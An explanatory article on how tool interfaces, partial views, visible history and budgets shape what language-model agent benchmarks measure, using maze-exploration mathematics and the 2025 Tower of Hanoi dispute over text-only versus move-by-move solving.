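# Evaluating language-model agents with tools and in text only: how tool interfaces, partial views and visible history change what a benchmark measures

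## The parts of an agent benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's work on them. In most benchmarks for early large language models, the model received one question and gave one answer, which a grader checked. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in steps and can act between them. An agent might search the web, run a program or move a piece on a board, then read the result before choosing its next action. Many tasks can be given in either form. For example, a researcher can draw a whole maze in the prompt (the text that goes into the model) and ask for the way out, or can put the model at the entrance and let it request one step at a time.

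The two mazes differ in more than the use of tools, so the gap between their scores may reflect more than the effect of the tools. In the printed maze, the model has the entire map. In the stepwise maze, it may have only the walls around one square, it may or may not have a list of the squares it has already visited, and it has to write each step in a form that a program can read.

### Model, agent and harness

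A language model only produces text. Some of that text may be a request, which other software has to carry out. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes this as a contract between an application and a model. The surrounding software is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

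*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a fuller list of what the harness determines: what text the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records, how results come back, what happens after a failure and when the run may end. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four stricter conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can observe and change an environment; active management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A program that pastes the whole history into every prompt fails the third condition. Some benchmark programs do little more than that, so a looser definition is more useful for comparing benchmarks: the harness is whatever software builds the prompts, runs the tool calls,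 keeps the history and stops the run.

The word "harness" also has an older sense, which still causes confusion. Software testers call the scripts that run and observe a program a test harness, and machine-learning researchers adopted the term for programs that run a model through a set of tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the steps and grades the results, from an agent harness, which lets the model act. An agent's score therefore measures the model and its agent harness together. The same guide defines a trial as one attempt at a task, a transcript as the complete record of a trial, and an outcome as the state of the environment at the end of the trial. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

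### One turn of the loop

*ReAct* (2022) gave the agent loop its usual form for language models. The model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and after each action it receives an observation, which is whatever the environment or a tool returns. For the paper's question sets, the tool was an interface to Wikipedia.

In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the loop starts when the harness assembles a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any task. It includes a persona, stored memory, conventions for each tool, facts about the environment and rules of behaviour. The harness then adds the current state of the conversation and calls the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* warns that tool descriptions in the prompt count against the context limit, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. The limit is measured in tokens,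 which are words or fragments of words.

The OpenAI guide uses a weather tool as its example. In slightly simplified form, the tool's schema, a call to it and the response look like this:

```
SCHEMA
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Current weather in one city",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string"},
     "units": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
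   "required": ["location", "units"]}}

CALL
{"call_id": "c1", "name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France",
               "units": "celsius"}}

RESPONSE
{"call_id": "c1",
 "output": {"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}}
```

The schema formally describes the fields and types that a call must have. This one requires a location, given as text, and a unit, which can take only two values. The model receives the schema but not the code behind it, so until the first response arrives, its only information about the tool is the name, the description and the fields.

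After the model has written its call, a parser turns the text into a tool name and a list of arguments. Models write calls in many ways, and the parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) accepts several, including a line of Python, JSON (the bracketed notation in the example) inside XML-style tags, and plain JSON with any of several names for the same field. If the parser can't read the text in any accepted form, it records an empty list and the call is lost.

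The harness now runs the tool, and this step can also fail. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, separates two kinds of error. A protocol error is a request with the wrong structure. A tool execution error occurs when the tool receives the request but cannot fulfil it, perhaps because a date is in the wrong format. The standard recommends that harnesses pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. Whether a harness does this matters for a benchmark, because an error message is an observation and may contain a useful hint.

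The harness then adds the result to the history and calls the model again with the updated history. In the weather example, the model responds to the second call with a sentence about Paris and no further tool request, so the loop ends. On a long task, the history may outgrow the context limit. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* checks for this on each pass and shortens the history once it crosses a threshold. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats selecting and compressing earlier material as a normal function of the harness.

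A run can also end because it has used up a budget. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes caps on turns, messages, tokens, time and money. A turn is one response from the model. A cap on messages is tighter than the same cap on turns because each tool result also counts as a message. Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, nearly always as incorrect, so an agent that used up its budget looks the same in the final percentage as one that gave a wrong answer.

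Two benchmarks with the same token budget can allow very different numbers of turns, depending on which tokens they count. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the harness sends the entire history every time. Turn *t* then uses about 1,000 × *t* tokens, and *n* turns use about 500 × *n*(*n* + 1). A cap of 500,000 tokens stops such a run after 31 turns. Inspect can also count only the tokens that the model writes. If the model writes 200 per turn, the same cap would allow 2,500 turns.

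### The loop in symbols

Let *q* be the task as the user states it and Φ the descriptions of the available tools. At step *t* the model produces an action *a*ₜ, usually a tool call, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTool*, define the history *h*ₜ as the task plus all earlier actions and observations:

*h*ₜ = (*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

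*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *h*ₜ, Φ)

The second line describes how the model chooses an action. The policy π is the model's rule for choosing, and the vertical bar means "given". The sign ~ means the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. Once the observation arrives, the harness appends the pair (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) to the history to get *h*ₜ₊₁.

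These formulas leave out the state *s*ₜ, the full condition of the environment at step *t*: every wall of the maze and the agent's position in it, or every row of a database. An action can change the state, and it yields an observation:

(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) → (*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ)

The model receives only the observations, never *s*ₜ itself. In the weather example, the state includes the weather everywhere, but *o*₁ contains only the temperature in one city.

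Problems of this kind were called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, long before language models existed. In a POMDP, an agent has to act in a world that it cannot see completely, and it gets only clues about the world's current state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and the action, not on how the world reached that state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the idea with a robot in an office building. The robot can observe only its immediate surroundings, its movements sometimes fail, and one corridor looks much like another. A POMDP consists of sets of states, actions and possible observations, rules giving the probability of each next state and each observation, and a reward for each action in each state.

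An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how history helps an agent work out where it is. Four squares lie in a row, the goal is the third, and the other three look identical. The agent starts on one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. It moves east nine times in ten and west otherwise. If a wall blocks it, it stays put. If the agent then does not observe the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The observation alone fits all three squares equally well, but combining it with the remembered action makes the first square unlikely. Such a list of probabilities is called a belief state. Language-model agents do not usually have a component that computes one, so they have to work from the text of the history.

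### One prompt, one answer

The text-only setting has no loop. The model receives *q* and produces an answer *y* ~ π( · | *q*). It may reason at length before answering, but nothing outside the model responds until it has finished. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats this as the limiting case of an agent, with one model call and no external action. The most important budget is usually the cap on the length of that one response.

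Everything the task requires must therefore be in the prompt or come from the model's training. According to *GABench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), earlier benchmarks for problems about graphs, meaning networks of nodes joined by edges, mostly wrote the graph into the prompt and asked a question about it. GABench keeps the graph in an external environment and gives the agent 84 tools for querying and analysing it. Nine of the ten earlier benchmarks it lists use graphs of at most 160 nodes, while its own graphs range from 26 nodes to more than 3.7 million. The largest graphs are too big to fit in a prompt, so a comparison between GABench and an older benchmark would mix the effect of tools with the effect of scale.

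### Four design choices

Even when the task and its size are fixed, the designer of a tool-augmented benchmark must make four choices that are either made by default or don't arise in a text-only benchmark.

The view determines how much of the state an observation contains. With a local view, the agent sees only the part of the environment next to its current position, such as the walls around one square. With a full view, the prompt contains the whole relevant environment, as a text-only version of the maze normally would.

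The visible history is the part of *h*ₜ that the harness shows the model at each step. It can be everything, the last few steps, a summary or nothing. The stored record can differ from the visible one. When Du and colleagues generated training data, they stored a full record but gave the model a shortened one with summaries of older tool responses.

A tool's responses are fixed if the same call in the same state always returns the same answer, as with a calculator. Responses from a search engine on the live web can vary. Designers sometimes fix a response by replacing the real operation. For example, GABench's machine-learning tools check the agent's parameters and return a preset accuracy without training anything. This saves computation and keeps the evaluation stable, but the agent can't use the accuracy to tell how good its choices were.

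Finally, the schema determines the form an action must take. In a maze, a move might be the word "north", a pair of coordinates or a JSON object with three required fields. A text-only benchmark can also require a strict format, but the model has to follow it only once, whereas an agent has to follow the schema at every step.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, list system prompts, memory formats, tool definitions and changing environments among the factors that make models hard to compare. They propose one shared harness with static, reproducible environments, but acknowledge the drawback that real agents work in environments that change. A common standard would make models easier to compare, but it would not by itself establish what the test measures.

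### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark score measures performance on a set of tasks, but readers usually want to draw conclusions about an ability. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports those conclusions. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers assess traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

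A benchmark can be reliable without being valid. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) defines reliability as agreement between measurements under the same conditions. A maze benchmark could return the same score on every run and still measure mainly whether a model can format a move. Validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test alone, a point *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A maze result may be good evidence that a model in a certain harness gets out of small mazes, but poor evidence that the model can plan.

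An agent that escapes from 60 mazes out of 100 scores 60%, whatever caused the 40 failures. It may not have known a standard method, such as keeping one hand on the wall (a lack of knowledge). If it had the full map, it may have traced the route wrongly (a failure of reasoning). If it had only a local view, it may never have tried the right corridor (a failure of exploration), or it may have walked in circles because it lost track of where it had been (a failure of memory). It may also have written "go north" where the schema required "N".

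The grader is another source of ambiguity. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task and failed the test as written, although the company judged that the customer got a better result. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure service to the customer or adherence to the expected procedure, and a single pass-or-fail mark cannot record both.

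Bean and colleagues recommend testing some of these ingredients directly. If a benchmark requires background knowledge but does not aim to measure it, the evaluator can test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. If it requires a strict format, the evaluator can test formatting separately and allow retries. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required structured output such as JSON for at least some answers. Exploration and memory are harder to separate, because how much of each a task requires depends on what the harness shows the model. To isolate them, an experimenter has to keep the model and the task constant and change one part of the harness at a time.

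## What limited views and memory imply in principle

Some consequences of a benchmark's design follow from definitions and a little arithmetic, before anyone runs a model. The view and the use of tools are separate choices, so a maze benchmark can combine them in four ways:

| | Full view | Local view |
|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | The prompt contains the whole maze, and the model writes out a route | The prompt describes a part of the maze that a program has already sampled, and the model answers from that |
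| **Tools** | The model has the whole maze and also moves through it step by step | The model finds out about one square at a time, by moving or asking |

Many studies compare the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026), for example, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on ten-by-ten mazes. In the text-only setting, the prompt contained the whole maze. In the tool-augmented setting, the model could use a tool to find out which squares next to a given square were open. GPT-4.1 solved one of ten mazes from text and all ten with tools, while GPT-4o solved one from text and six with tools.

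The other two combinations are also possible. *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation via Random Walks* (Maurya and Liu, 2026) combined text with a partial view. A program took random walks through graphs of up to 2.39 million nodes, and the model had to estimate properties such as the number of nodes from a summary of the walk. A harness could combine tools with a full view by printing the whole map after every move.

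Writing *p* for the success rate in each setting, the usual comparison splits into two effects:

*p*(tools, local) − *p*(text, full) = [*p*(tools, full) − *p*(text, full)] + [*p*(tools, local) − *p*(tools, full)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of adding tools while the map stays in view, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of then removing the map. A total gain of 40 percentage points (pp) could be 60 from the tools and −20 from losing the map, or 40 from the tools and 0 from losing the map. Statisticians call this inability to separate the two effects confounding. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines it as losing the ability to estimate some effects.

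### A maze with seven squares

In this small maze, S is the start, G is the exit and C is a dead end:

```
S --- A --- D --- E --- G
      |
      B --- C
```

With the full view, the task is to compute a path. The model can work out the shortest route, S–A–D–E–G, before it makes any of the four moves.

With a local view, the agent has to explore, because nothing at A shows which corridor leads to the exit. In depth-first search, a standard method, the agent takes a corridor it hasn't tried and goes back the way it came when none is left. If it tries D first, it reaches the exit in four moves. If it tries B first, it needs eight (S–A–B–C–B–A–D–E–G). An agent that picks between B and D with equal probability needs six moves on average. A benchmark that stopped every run after six moves would fail this agent half the time, even though it had made no mistake.

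Depth-first search crosses each edge at most twice, once going forward and once coming back, so a graph with *m* edges takes at most 2*m* moves, or 12 here. If the agent can recognise a neighbouring node that it has already visited, it need only cross the *n* − 1 edges that lead to new nodes, where *n* is the number of nodes. Klimm (2026), in *A Sublogarithmic Competitive Algorithm for Online Graph Exploration*, considers an agent that must visit every node and return to its start. When all edges have the same length, depth-first search takes at most twice as many moves as the best tour with a map, and no deterministic method can guarantee a better ratio. On a tree, which is a graph without loops, a map saves no moves on this task, so visiting all seven squares and returning takes 12 moves with or without one. The value of a map depends on the goal, since it can halve the number of moves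 needed to find the exit.

It also depends on whether the agent can read the map. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. A robot that misreads more than 5% of new maps would do better to look through the windows. Some of the models in *GraphWalk* may have had a similar problem, since without tools they often wrote routes that jumped between squares or went through walls.

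### What chance achieves

A random walk picks among the available exits with equal probability at each step. In a maze without loops, getting through a passage for the first time takes 2*k* + 1 moves on average, where *k* is the number of passages behind the walker. The four passages from S to G therefore take 1, 7, 9 and 11 moves, or 28 in total. In a long corridor, the average grows with the square of the distance. *Random Walks on Graphs* (Lovász, 1993) shows that a walker starting at the closed end needs *n*² moves on average to reach a point *n* squares away, so ten squares take 100 moves.

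A random walk also takes at most 2*m*(*n* − 1) moves on average to visit every node, which is a classical bound. In the long run, the walk crosses each edge in each direction once every 2*m* moves on average, so a round trip between two neighbouring nodes takes at most 2*m* moves on average. Some set of *n* − 1 edges connects all the nodes, and a walker that has made a round trip between the ends of each one has visited every node. The lecture notes *Random walks on graphs and electrical networks* give a more detailed proof. For the seven-square maze, the bound is 72 moves. Since *m* can be as large as about *n*²/2, the bound can grow with the cube of *n*. Some graphs are nearly that slow to explore. According to Lovász, escaping a dense cluster of nodes with a long corridor attached takes on the order of *n*³ moves.

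This changes the chance baseline, the score that random behaviour would earn. Suppose a text-only answer consists of four legal moves from S, chosen at random. It is right with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12, because A has three exits and D and E have two each. With tools, a random walker can keep going until it finds the exit or runs out of moves:

| Move limit | Chance that a random walk reaches G |
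|---|---|
| 4 | 8% |
| 12 | 34% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 50 | 85% |

A score of 60% would be far above chance in the text-only version and well below chance in a tool-augmented version with 50 moves. Interpreting the two scores requires a random baseline for each version, run under that version's limit.

### Why one revisit can be a trap

The random walker has no memory, yet it gets out eventually. A deterministic agent without memory may never do so. Suppose that the maze does not change, that a move from a given square always has the same result, and that the agent's observation depends only on its current square. Suppose also that the agent always responds to the same observation with the same action. Its next square then depends only on its present one:

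*x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ)

If the agent is on the same square at steps *i* and *j*, with *i* < *j*, then *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ᵢ) = *F*(*x*ⱼ) = *x*ⱼ₊₁. The same holds for every later step, so the agent repeats the same *j* − *i* moves forever. If it has not reached the exit by step *j*, it never will. So if the agent ever gets out of a maze of *n* squares, it does so within *n* − 1 moves.

Such an agent cannot back out of a dead end. To leave C it has to pass through B, where its fixed choice is to go to C, so it moves back and forth between the two. It escapes from the seven-square maze only if its choices at A, D and E are all correct. If those choices were fixed at random, its chance of escaping would be 1/12, the same as for the random written route, and a larger move limit would not raise it.

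A limited view causes more trouble when different places look alike. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. The agent may end up in either of two places that look the same ("hall") but require opposite moves. Any fixed rule that uses only the current observation takes infinitely many steps on average. The best random rule goes east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59, and west otherwise.

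Ghosh and colleagues produced the same failure outside navigation. Their agent had to label a picture of a piece of clothing and could keep guessing until it was right. Standard training gave a deterministic agent that either succeeded at once or made the same wrong guess every time. An agent that worked by elimination, trying its second choice after its first had failed, did better on new pictures. A language model that retries a tool call can work by elimination only if the harness shows it which calls have already failed.

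The proof does not apply when the harness samples the model's actions from a probability distribution, as most do, or when the prompt changes on every visit because it includes the number of moves left. In either case, the agent may still repeat the same mistake many times. If a model picks the wrong corridor with probability 0.99 each time it returns to a junction, it makes 99 wrong trips on average before the first right one. Language-model agents do sometimes repeat themselves, but it takes an experiment to determine whether a missing history is the cause.

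### Ways out of the loop, and their costs

In the seven-square maze, an agent that chooses at random takes 28 moves on average, while depth-first search, which uses memory, takes at most eight. Even a little memory can be enough. In a maze without loops, the agent only has to remember which way it came in and take the next exit clockwise, which is the same as keeping one hand on the wall. In a maze with loops, this rule can lead the agent round in circles.

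A longer, limited memory doesn't remove the problem. With *n* squares and *K* possible memory states, a deterministic agent has *nK* combinations of square and memory, and its run repeats once a combination recurs. Fraigniaud and colleagues proved in *Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton* that for every such agent there is a graph of at most *K* + 1 nodes that it cannot fully explore, provided the nodes carry no labels. A harness that shows a model only the last few steps limits its memory in this way, unless the model can keep notes elsewhere.

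A full history has no such limit, but it grows with the maze. Beame, Borodin and colleagues (1996) compare the two extremes in *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Undirected Graph Traversal by Graph Automata*. On a graph with *n* vertices and *m* edges, depth-first search takes time proportional to *m* + *n* but needs memory proportional to *n*. A random walk needs memory proportional only to the logarithm of *n* but takes expected time proportional to *mn*. For one class of graph-walking machines, they proved that any method as fast as depth-first search must also use that much memory. In a language-model agent, this memory takes up context.

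An agent can also store its memory in the environment. *Color Complexity of Recolorable Graph Exploration* (Hiraoka, Imori and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that remembers nothing but can repaint the node it stands on and see the colours of its neighbours. Six colours are enough for it to explore any connected graph, return to the start and stop. Three are enough if the graph is a tree, but two are too few even for three nodes in a row.

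A simple "visited" mark may therefore not be enough. When an agent in the seven-square maze comes back from C to B, both of B's neighbours already have marks. A fixed rule may send the agent to C again, and it is then stuck because no mark changes after that. It helps to count how often the agent has used each passage. It has used the passage between A and B once and the one between B and C twice, so a rule of taking the least-used passage leads it back to A and then on to D. Cooper, Ilcinkas and colleagues proved in *Derandomizing Random Walks in Undirected Graphs Using Locally Fair Exploration Strategies* that this rule covers any graph in a number of moves at most proportional to *m* times the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes. The similar rule of taking the passage that has gone unused for longest can need exponentially many moves on some graphs. A designer who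 stores timestamps instead of counts could make the same maze much harder for an agent that relies on them.

### The parts of a with-tools difference

The difference between a with-tools score and a text-only score therefore combines the effects of information, computation, feedback after each step, output length, format and budget. Some of these favour the agent with tools, and others favour the text-only model. *GraphWalk* shows how many of them can change at once.

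Instead of the map, the agent with tools received each square's straight-line distance to the goal, a mark on squares it had visited, and a number recording the order of visits. Ghandi and colleagues write that the distance played an important role because it gave the agent a sense of direction. A local view without this added information would have been a harder test.

The agent also did more computation. GPT-4.1 took an average of 13 seconds per maze without tools and 127 seconds with them, making about 21 tool calls per maze. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, could reason at length before answering, and they solved all ten mazes from the text alone in under 50 seconds each. This suggests that a lack of working time explains much of the other models' weaker performance, although reasoning models also differ from them in training.

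Feedback matters because errors accumulate. Every maze in *GraphWalk* needed a route of at least 15 steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently, writes 15 correct steps in a row only 46% of the time. If every error is an illegal move, and a tool rejects it and allows one retry per step, the figure rises to 96%, even though the model is no better at choosing a step.

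The agent also had less to write. A text-only model had to produce the whole route in one answer, while the agent could call a second tool that assembled a connected path from the squares it had visited. Formatting, however, puts the agent at a disadvantage. If a model writes 99% of its calls correctly and one unreadable call ends the run, it completes 21 calls 81% of the time.

Researchers can separate some of these parts, for example by pasting a tool's output into the prompt of a model that has no tools. Budget is harder to equalise because the two settings use it differently. In the 127 seconds that GPT-4.1 took with tools, it could have written nearly ten text-only answers. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being right, and a program checked ten answers and kept any valid route, the text-only score would rise from 10% to 65% without the model calling any tools.

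## Tower of Hanoi written out in text and played move by move

Text-only scores depend partly on conditions such as the length of the answer and the need to track every change without outside help. Researchers often overlook this and treat the scores as a measure of reasoning alone, to which tools add something. A 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle, concerned these conditions.

The puzzle has three pegs, with *N* disks stacked by size on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other *N* − 1 disks must be on the spare peg before the largest disk can move to the third peg, and then they must be moved on top of the largest disk. The minimum number of moves is therefore *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1, which gives 2^*N* − 1. Three disks take seven moves, and each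 extra disk roughly doubles the number. The whole position fits on one line of text, so a benchmark can show it to the model in full with or without tools.

### The collapse at eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, first published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of counters. In River Crossing, the solver ferries pairs of people under constraints, and in Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks. Each puzzle can be made harder by adding one piece at a time, without changing its logic.

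The models had no tools. They received the rules in a prompt and had to write a complete list of moves, each giving the disk, the peg it left and the peg it went to. A simulator then replayed the list. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main tests compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size.

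Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 18.2% at eight disks to near zero at nine. Around the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of budget left. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt made little difference.

In a later revision, Shojaee and colleagues explained why they had barred tools. They wanted to assess how models understand a problem and carry out its steps, and they wrote that tool use "would tell us nothing" about either, because programs that solve these puzzles probably appear in the training data. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the students understand the method.

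### How long the answer is

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus, replied that the apparent failures reflected limits on output. Lawsen counted about ten tokens per move, and the table applies that figure to the 64,000-token limit. Its last column shows how often a model would get the whole list of moves right if each move independently had a 99.9% chance of being correct.

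| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit | Whole list right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | almost 0 |

With 13 or more disks, the shortest solution doesn't fit within the token limit, so a score of zero at those sizes isn't evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later removed sizes above 12. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt also asked models to include complete move lists in their reasoning. A model that wrote the 12-disk list once in its reasoning and again in its answer would need 81,900 tokens.

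But the limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, because the full list of moves takes up only 4% of the limit at that size. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models rewrote the full list at every step of their reasoning, in which case they would have reached the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in a ten-disk answer typically came within about the first 100 moves, or roughly the first 1,000 tokens of the list.

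Lawsen's revised argument is that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. One model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They gave six models 30 problems at each size up to 12 disks, and used a panel of language models to separate wrong attempts from answers that gave up because of length. Giving up accounted for 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7% of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

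For two of the models in Apple's study, this supports Lawsen's point that a text-only score can mix inability with refusal. But the refusals became more common as disks were added, so they probably explain more of the failures at 12 disks than at eight. A model that gave up might still have made a mistake if it had continued.

### Small errors over many moves

Another possible explanation, based on the last column of the table, is that errors accumulate over a long list of moves, as they can over a long maze route.

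Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. They always used ten disks but asked for only the first *c* moves. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and they supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule writes the move number in binary and counts from the right to the first 1, which gives the disk's rank by size. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell sharply as *c* grew for all three models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

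Independent errors, as in the table, did not fit their data well. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up inside the model until one of them changes a token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* *c*²))

Suppose a model gets 50 moves right 94% of the time. The formula then predicts success rates of about 50% for 100 moves, 16% for 200 and 4% for 400. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so adding three disks would lower the success rate from 94% to about 4%.

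Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that the collapse comes from accumulated errors and not from a failure of reasoning. The fit does show that a sudden collapse can have a gradual cause, but it doesn't rule out other causes, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline. Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether random sampling was to blame by turning it off in DeepSeek-R1, which still collapsed at eight disks. That result counts against unlucky sampling, but not against inaccuracies in the model's internal calculations, which turning off sampling doesn't remove.

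### Asking for a program

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores or number of trials, and acknowledges in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for a strong statistical test.

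This was still a text-only test, because the models wrote the function without running it. It measured whether they could state the method. The number of disks hardly mattered, since the same short function works for three disks or 15. Writing that function is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could have reproduced it from memory.

The result suggests that the models knew how to solve the puzzle. Apple's own experiment also suggests this, because models given the algorithm failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The evidence from both sides therefore indicates that the problem was in carrying out the method. Researchers still dispute whether carrying out a known method by hand, hundreds of times in a row, is a good test of reasoning.

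Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work. His reply also weakens the case for barring tools, because a model that writes a correct program and has a computer run it is using the computer for that purpose.

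### Solving the puzzle in stages

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, still asked for a list of moves, but in short pieces. Each prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the model did reasonably well up to seven disks but failed consistently from about eight.

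Each answer was now short, so the length of a single response could not fully explain the collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle, but their experiment doesn't establish this. An eight-disk solution still needs at least 255 moves, and an illegal move in any stage ruins it, so errors could accumulate as before. Ten trials is also a small number, since a system that succeeded 20% of the time would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

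They also had two copies of the model take turns. This setup did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials, the pair kept making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

The same study corrected a separate flaw in the River Crossing test. As Lawsen had pointed out, Apple's version included unsolvable puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the larger cases. They note that their models mostly failed even the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

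### Playing through tool calls

Su, Marques and colleagues (October 2025) turned the puzzle into an interactive environment in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. The model called one tool to move a disk and another to end the game. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each call, and the harness showed the model its full history of moves. Su and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 in this environment on puzzles of up to eight disks, and compared them with the same models writing the whole solution in one answer.

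Performance still collapsed when the model played move by move, and the collapse began with fewer disks than in the text-only version, even though the model no longer had to work out the position and an illegal move no longer ended the attempt. Both versions showed the full puzzle, so the comparison avoids the main confound in the maze experiments, where giving the agent tools also meant taking away the map.

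The failing agents went round in loops. At eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a sequence of moves they had already tried. Their prompts contained the full history, so missing history can't explain the loops. As the puzzle grew, their choices became less like an optimal player's and also less like a random player's, which suggests fixed habits. Su and colleagues think the written version may be easier because a model can recall a complete solution from its training data, whereas an agent has to respond to each position as it arises. They did not test this directly, as they could have by relabelling the disks.

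The evidence is limited because the study ran each condition once and tested only two models in the interactive version, neither in its reasoning mode. The study shows that returning the position after every move isn't always enough to prevent a collapse, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how much the tools helped or hurt.

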